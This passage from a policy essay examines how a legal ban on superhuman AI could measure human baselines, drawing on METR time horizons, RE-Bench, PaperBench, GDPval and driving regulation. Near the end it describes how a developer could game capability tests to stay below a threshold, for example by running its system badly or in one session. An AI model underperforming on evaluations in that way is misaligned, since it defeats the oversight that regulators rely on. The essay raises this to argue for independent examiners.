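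Vagueness arguments are weakest in extreme cases. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a statute clearly covers can't object that it is unclear how it applies to others. A developer whose system had beaten every living specialist by a wide margin would therefore gain little from a vagueness argument. The argument is stronger for systems near the threshold, and a company that wants the most capable lawful system will try to build one there.

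### What researchers leave out

In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines from AI evaluations. Their checklist covers how researchers design the comparison, recruit people, run the test, analyse the results and report them. They found existing methods neither rigorous nor well documented enough to support firm conclusions about differences between people and AI. Common faults included small samples and testing people under different conditions from the AI.

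*HumanVQA* (2026), a more recent audit, examined 101 reports on how well AI answers questions about images and found a human baseline in only 49. Only one report stated how long people had to answer, and only one gave their screen resolution. A defence lawyer would ask about both, since someone with ten seconds and a low-resolution screen may miss a detail that the AI can find.

Some researchers have tried to make such reporting routine. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, recommends that developers state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports with the standard and found that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently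 and a few not at all. The developers didn't write those reports for a court, but the tests they describe are the ones most likely to matter in a case about danger.

Full reporting can reveal that a "human baseline" isn't what a court would expect. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build useful software agents, had two people attempt each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. It let them use a coding assistant that ran on Claude Opus 4.8, then compared their work with software that Opus 4.8 had built. The better of the two people beat the AI on most tasks. That result is useful to a company deciding whether to keep its engineers, but it doesn't measure what unaided humans can do. A court that saw only the scores would not have known that the people had AI help.

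### A threshold based on ten people

Even a fully documented baseline is imprecise if few people take the test. Suppose a law bans any system that scores at least 15 points above the median practising specialist. Examiners test ten randomly chosen specialists, who score 32, 41, 48, 53, 58, 62, 66, 71, 77 and 88 out of 100. The median is 60, so the threshold seems to be 75.

Another ten specialists would probably have a different median. To see how different, consider the true median of the whole profession. Each person in the sample had a one in two chance of scoring below it. It can be lower than the second-lowest score, 41, only if no more than one of the ten scored below it. There are 11 ways for that to happen out of 2^10, or 1,024. The same reasoning applies at the top, so the chance that the true median lies between 41 and 77 is

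1 − 22/1,024 ≈ 98%

The real threshold could therefore be anywhere from 56 to 92. A system that scored 80 would appear to exceed the legal threshold by five points, but no juror could be sure that it did. Examiners could narrow the range by assuming that scores follow a bell curve. The average specialist would then probably score between 47 and 72, but the threshold would still be uncertain by about 12 points in each direction.

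The examiners would need about 190 specialists to estimate the median to within three points, if scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. Each human attempt in TasteVal cost about $9,000, so testing one field would cost about $1.7 million. Fifty fields would take 9,500 specialists and about $86 million. A large AI company could easily afford this, but recruiting that many specialists who are willing to work without AI would be harder.

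Testing more people also doesn't correct a biased sample. If the busiest and most capable specialists decline to take part, testing 190 of the others will give a precise measurement of the wrong group. If the baseline is the very best expert in a field, no feasible sample is large enough to measure it.

### How METR measures difficulty in human time

METR has tried to measure what AI can do by how long the same work takes people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software. They range from picking out a certain kind of file, which takes people a few seconds, to jobs of eight hours or more, such as making a trading program 30 times as fast. METR timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours.

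A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. The AI then tries each task about eight times. Its chance of success *p* usually falls as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *β* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the model's *time horizon*. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives a success rate of one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a person two hours.

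METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the AI runs, since AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance at every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

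A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% reliability were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the ratio is five and the curve holds, a model with a 40-hour horizon at 50% has an eight-hour horizon at 80% and about an 80-minute horizon at 95%. A legislature that used "tasks that take a person a week" as its threshold would also have to specify how often the AI must succeed.

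The choice of people matters just as much. METR hires contractors who have never seen the project, so its baseline is closer to a new employee's performance than to that of someone who knows the work. On a small set of METR's own software problems, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor eight hours could therefore take a maintainer anywhere from 27 to 96 minutes. Both groups are skilled, so a statute that referred to "a professional" could mean either.

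### How uncertain the horizons are

Each task's length usually comes from a few people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in METR's later set. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

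METR leaves out failed human attempts when it averages completion times. In the original study, professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks, or about half. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including the failures raises the AI models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because the tasks turn out to be harder than the successful times suggest. If METR's recruits were consistently faster or slower than typical professionals, by as much as individuals differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate of progress barely changed in any version of the analysis, which is reassuring for forecasters. But a court would need to know whether one system had crossed a line, and that depends on the system's horizon, which is measured less reliably than the rate of progress.

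The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take people half an hour. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a law set its margin as a multiple of human time, the same multiple would require very different improvements at different points on the scale.

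The uncertainty is greatest for the most capable systems, which are the ones a ban targets. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the test had few very long tasks and that the human completion times for those were more often guesses. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with those tasks. American judges consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit expert evidence, so the defence would likely challenge a twelvefold range.

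In November 2026, METR released longer and more open-ended tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The models did worse where the work required judgment. In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

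Human testing may not keep up with such rapid progress. If four people each spend a working month, or 167 hours, on each of four tasks, the total is 2,672 hours, which is more than all the human testing in METR's original study. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes a method that needs less human testing. It predicts how long people would take on a task from how difficult AI systems find it. This could be useful for research, but a prosecutor who relied on it would be using AI performance as evidence of what humans can do.

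### The winner can depend on the time limit

METR's *RE-Bench* (2024) showed that whether AI agents outperform human experts can depend on the time allowed, which none of the proposed bans specifies. It compared 61 human experts with the leading AI agents of the day on seven AI research problems. With two hours for each problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. When each side had 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, the experts scored twice as high.

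OpenAI found a similar reversal in *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which asked AI agents and people with or studying for doctorates in machine learning to reproduce the results of research papers from scratch. o1 was ahead in the early hours, but people overtook it after about a day. On three papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for o1.

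AI has improved greatly since then, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the recruited experts in TasteVal. But the reversal still occurs. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) compared AI coding agents with past contestants in a Japanese programming competition whose problems have no known perfect solution. The agents improved quickly, then levelled off within a day, while the ten best contestants kept improving and overtook them within days.

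| Test | AI ahead | People ahead |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, 2024 | at 2 hours | narrowly at 8 hours, clearly at 32 |
| PaperBench, 2025 | in the early hours | after about 24 hours |
| Programming competition, 2026 | in the early part of the contest | within days |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend. The competition result also makes people look slightly better than they are, because contestants who improved late were more likely to finish in the top ten and so be included in the comparison. The agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra, which might stay ahead for longer.

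An AI's score also depends on how examiners divide its time. In one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues found that three separate sessions produced a better solution than one long session with the same total amount of computing. The gain was 264 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which means the three sessions would beat the single one about 82% of the time. A developer that wanted to keep its system below a legal threshold would prefer the single session.

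A drafter could require examiners to test several time limits and count the AI's best result. That would catch a system that is superhuman for an hour, which may be long enough to break into a network. It would also cover many systems that people still outperform over a week. If the danger is a long campaign against a government, the week-long limit is more relevant.

### Professionals as judges

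Much professional work can't be scored automatically, so examiners have to ask other professionals which result is better. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) did this for 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote and completed tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a care plan. Others in the same occupation then compared the human and AI versions without knowing which was which.

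Graders rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, at least as good as the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2, though the model's work was clearly better in only about half of comparisons. GPT-5.2 would therefore have been covered by a ban on AI that "matches or exceeds" professionals most of the time, but might not have been covered by a ban on AI that "exceeds" them most of the time.

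GDPval is closer to ordinary work than most AI tests, but it compares the AI with a single professional's version of each task, and that version might be much better or worse than the occupation's average. The tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas a lawyer often has to find out what the client needs.

Disagreement among the graders limits what such a test can prove. They agreed with each other about 71% of the time. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each grader independently finds it with probability *q*. Two graders then agree with probability

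*q*^2 + (1 − *q*)^2

This equals 0.71 when *q* is about 0.82. A system that was truly better in every case would win only 82% of the comparisons, so it could not reach a legal threshold of 95%. Graders probably agree more often when one version is much better, so a far superior system would score above 82%. But a drafter should find out how often graders agree before choosing the percentage.

### How driving law turned a human standard into a test

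Legislators have already written a human baseline into law for one kind of AI. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish safety principles for self-driving vehicles, which must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The Act leaves measurement to the principles and to the tests officials carry out before they authorise a vehicle.

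UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that drive a car within a motorway lane, requires them to avoid the crashes that a competent and careful driver could avoid. The regulation includes a mathematical model of that driver. When another vehicle creates a danger, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise it and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity.

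At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels 19 metres before the model driver begins to brake, and about 42 metres before it stops. Suppose the vehicle in front swerves away and reveals a stationary car. If that car is 50 metres ahead, the model driver stops in time, so the system must too. If it is 30 metres ahead, the model driver would hit it, and the regulation doesn't require the system to avoid the crash.

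No real driver reacts in exactly 1.15 seconds every time. Regulators chose the figures from studies of human drivers, and different studies might have led to a stricter or looser model. But a manufacturer can do the calculation before building anything, and two courts would get the same answer. The model also stays the same even if real drivers come to rely heavily on driving aids.

Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, have used a similar model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Waymo reported that in simulations of fatal crashes, this driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions it had to respond to, and Waymo's system avoided 75%. In a comparison with real drivers, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles, the taxis had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over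 the same distance in the same cities.

Even these comparisons need adjustments. Waymo has to report minor collisions that human drivers often don't. The US road safety agency estimates that about 60% of crashes that only damage property go unreported, so a simple count would make human drivers look safer than they are. The researchers also have to adjust for where the taxis drive, since a mile in central San Francisco is riskier than a mile on an empty road.

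Comparing death rates takes far more driving because deaths are so rare. If human drivers have 1.09 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, the chance that an equally dangerous fleet would have none in *m* hundred million miles is e^(−1.09*m*), which falls to 5% when *m* is 2.75. So, as Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it was safer than people.

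Driving is still much easier to measure than cognitive work in general. It is a single task, and millions of people do it every day on the same roads as self-driving cars. Police and insurers have kept accident records for decades, and researchers can count injuries without relying on expert judgment. Nobody keeps comparable records of how well people draft contracts or plan research. A ban would cover thousands of such tasks, and a court would also need a way to weigh them against each other.

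Driving law also benefits from the manufacturer's incentives. A company seeking approval for a self-driving car has to show that the car is at least as good as a human driver, so it wants the car to perform at its best. Under a ban on superintelligence, the developer wants its system to fall short of the human baseline. It would gain from a test that gave people more time, used unusually capable specialists or ran the AI badly, so the examiners would have to be independent of the developer and have full access to the system.
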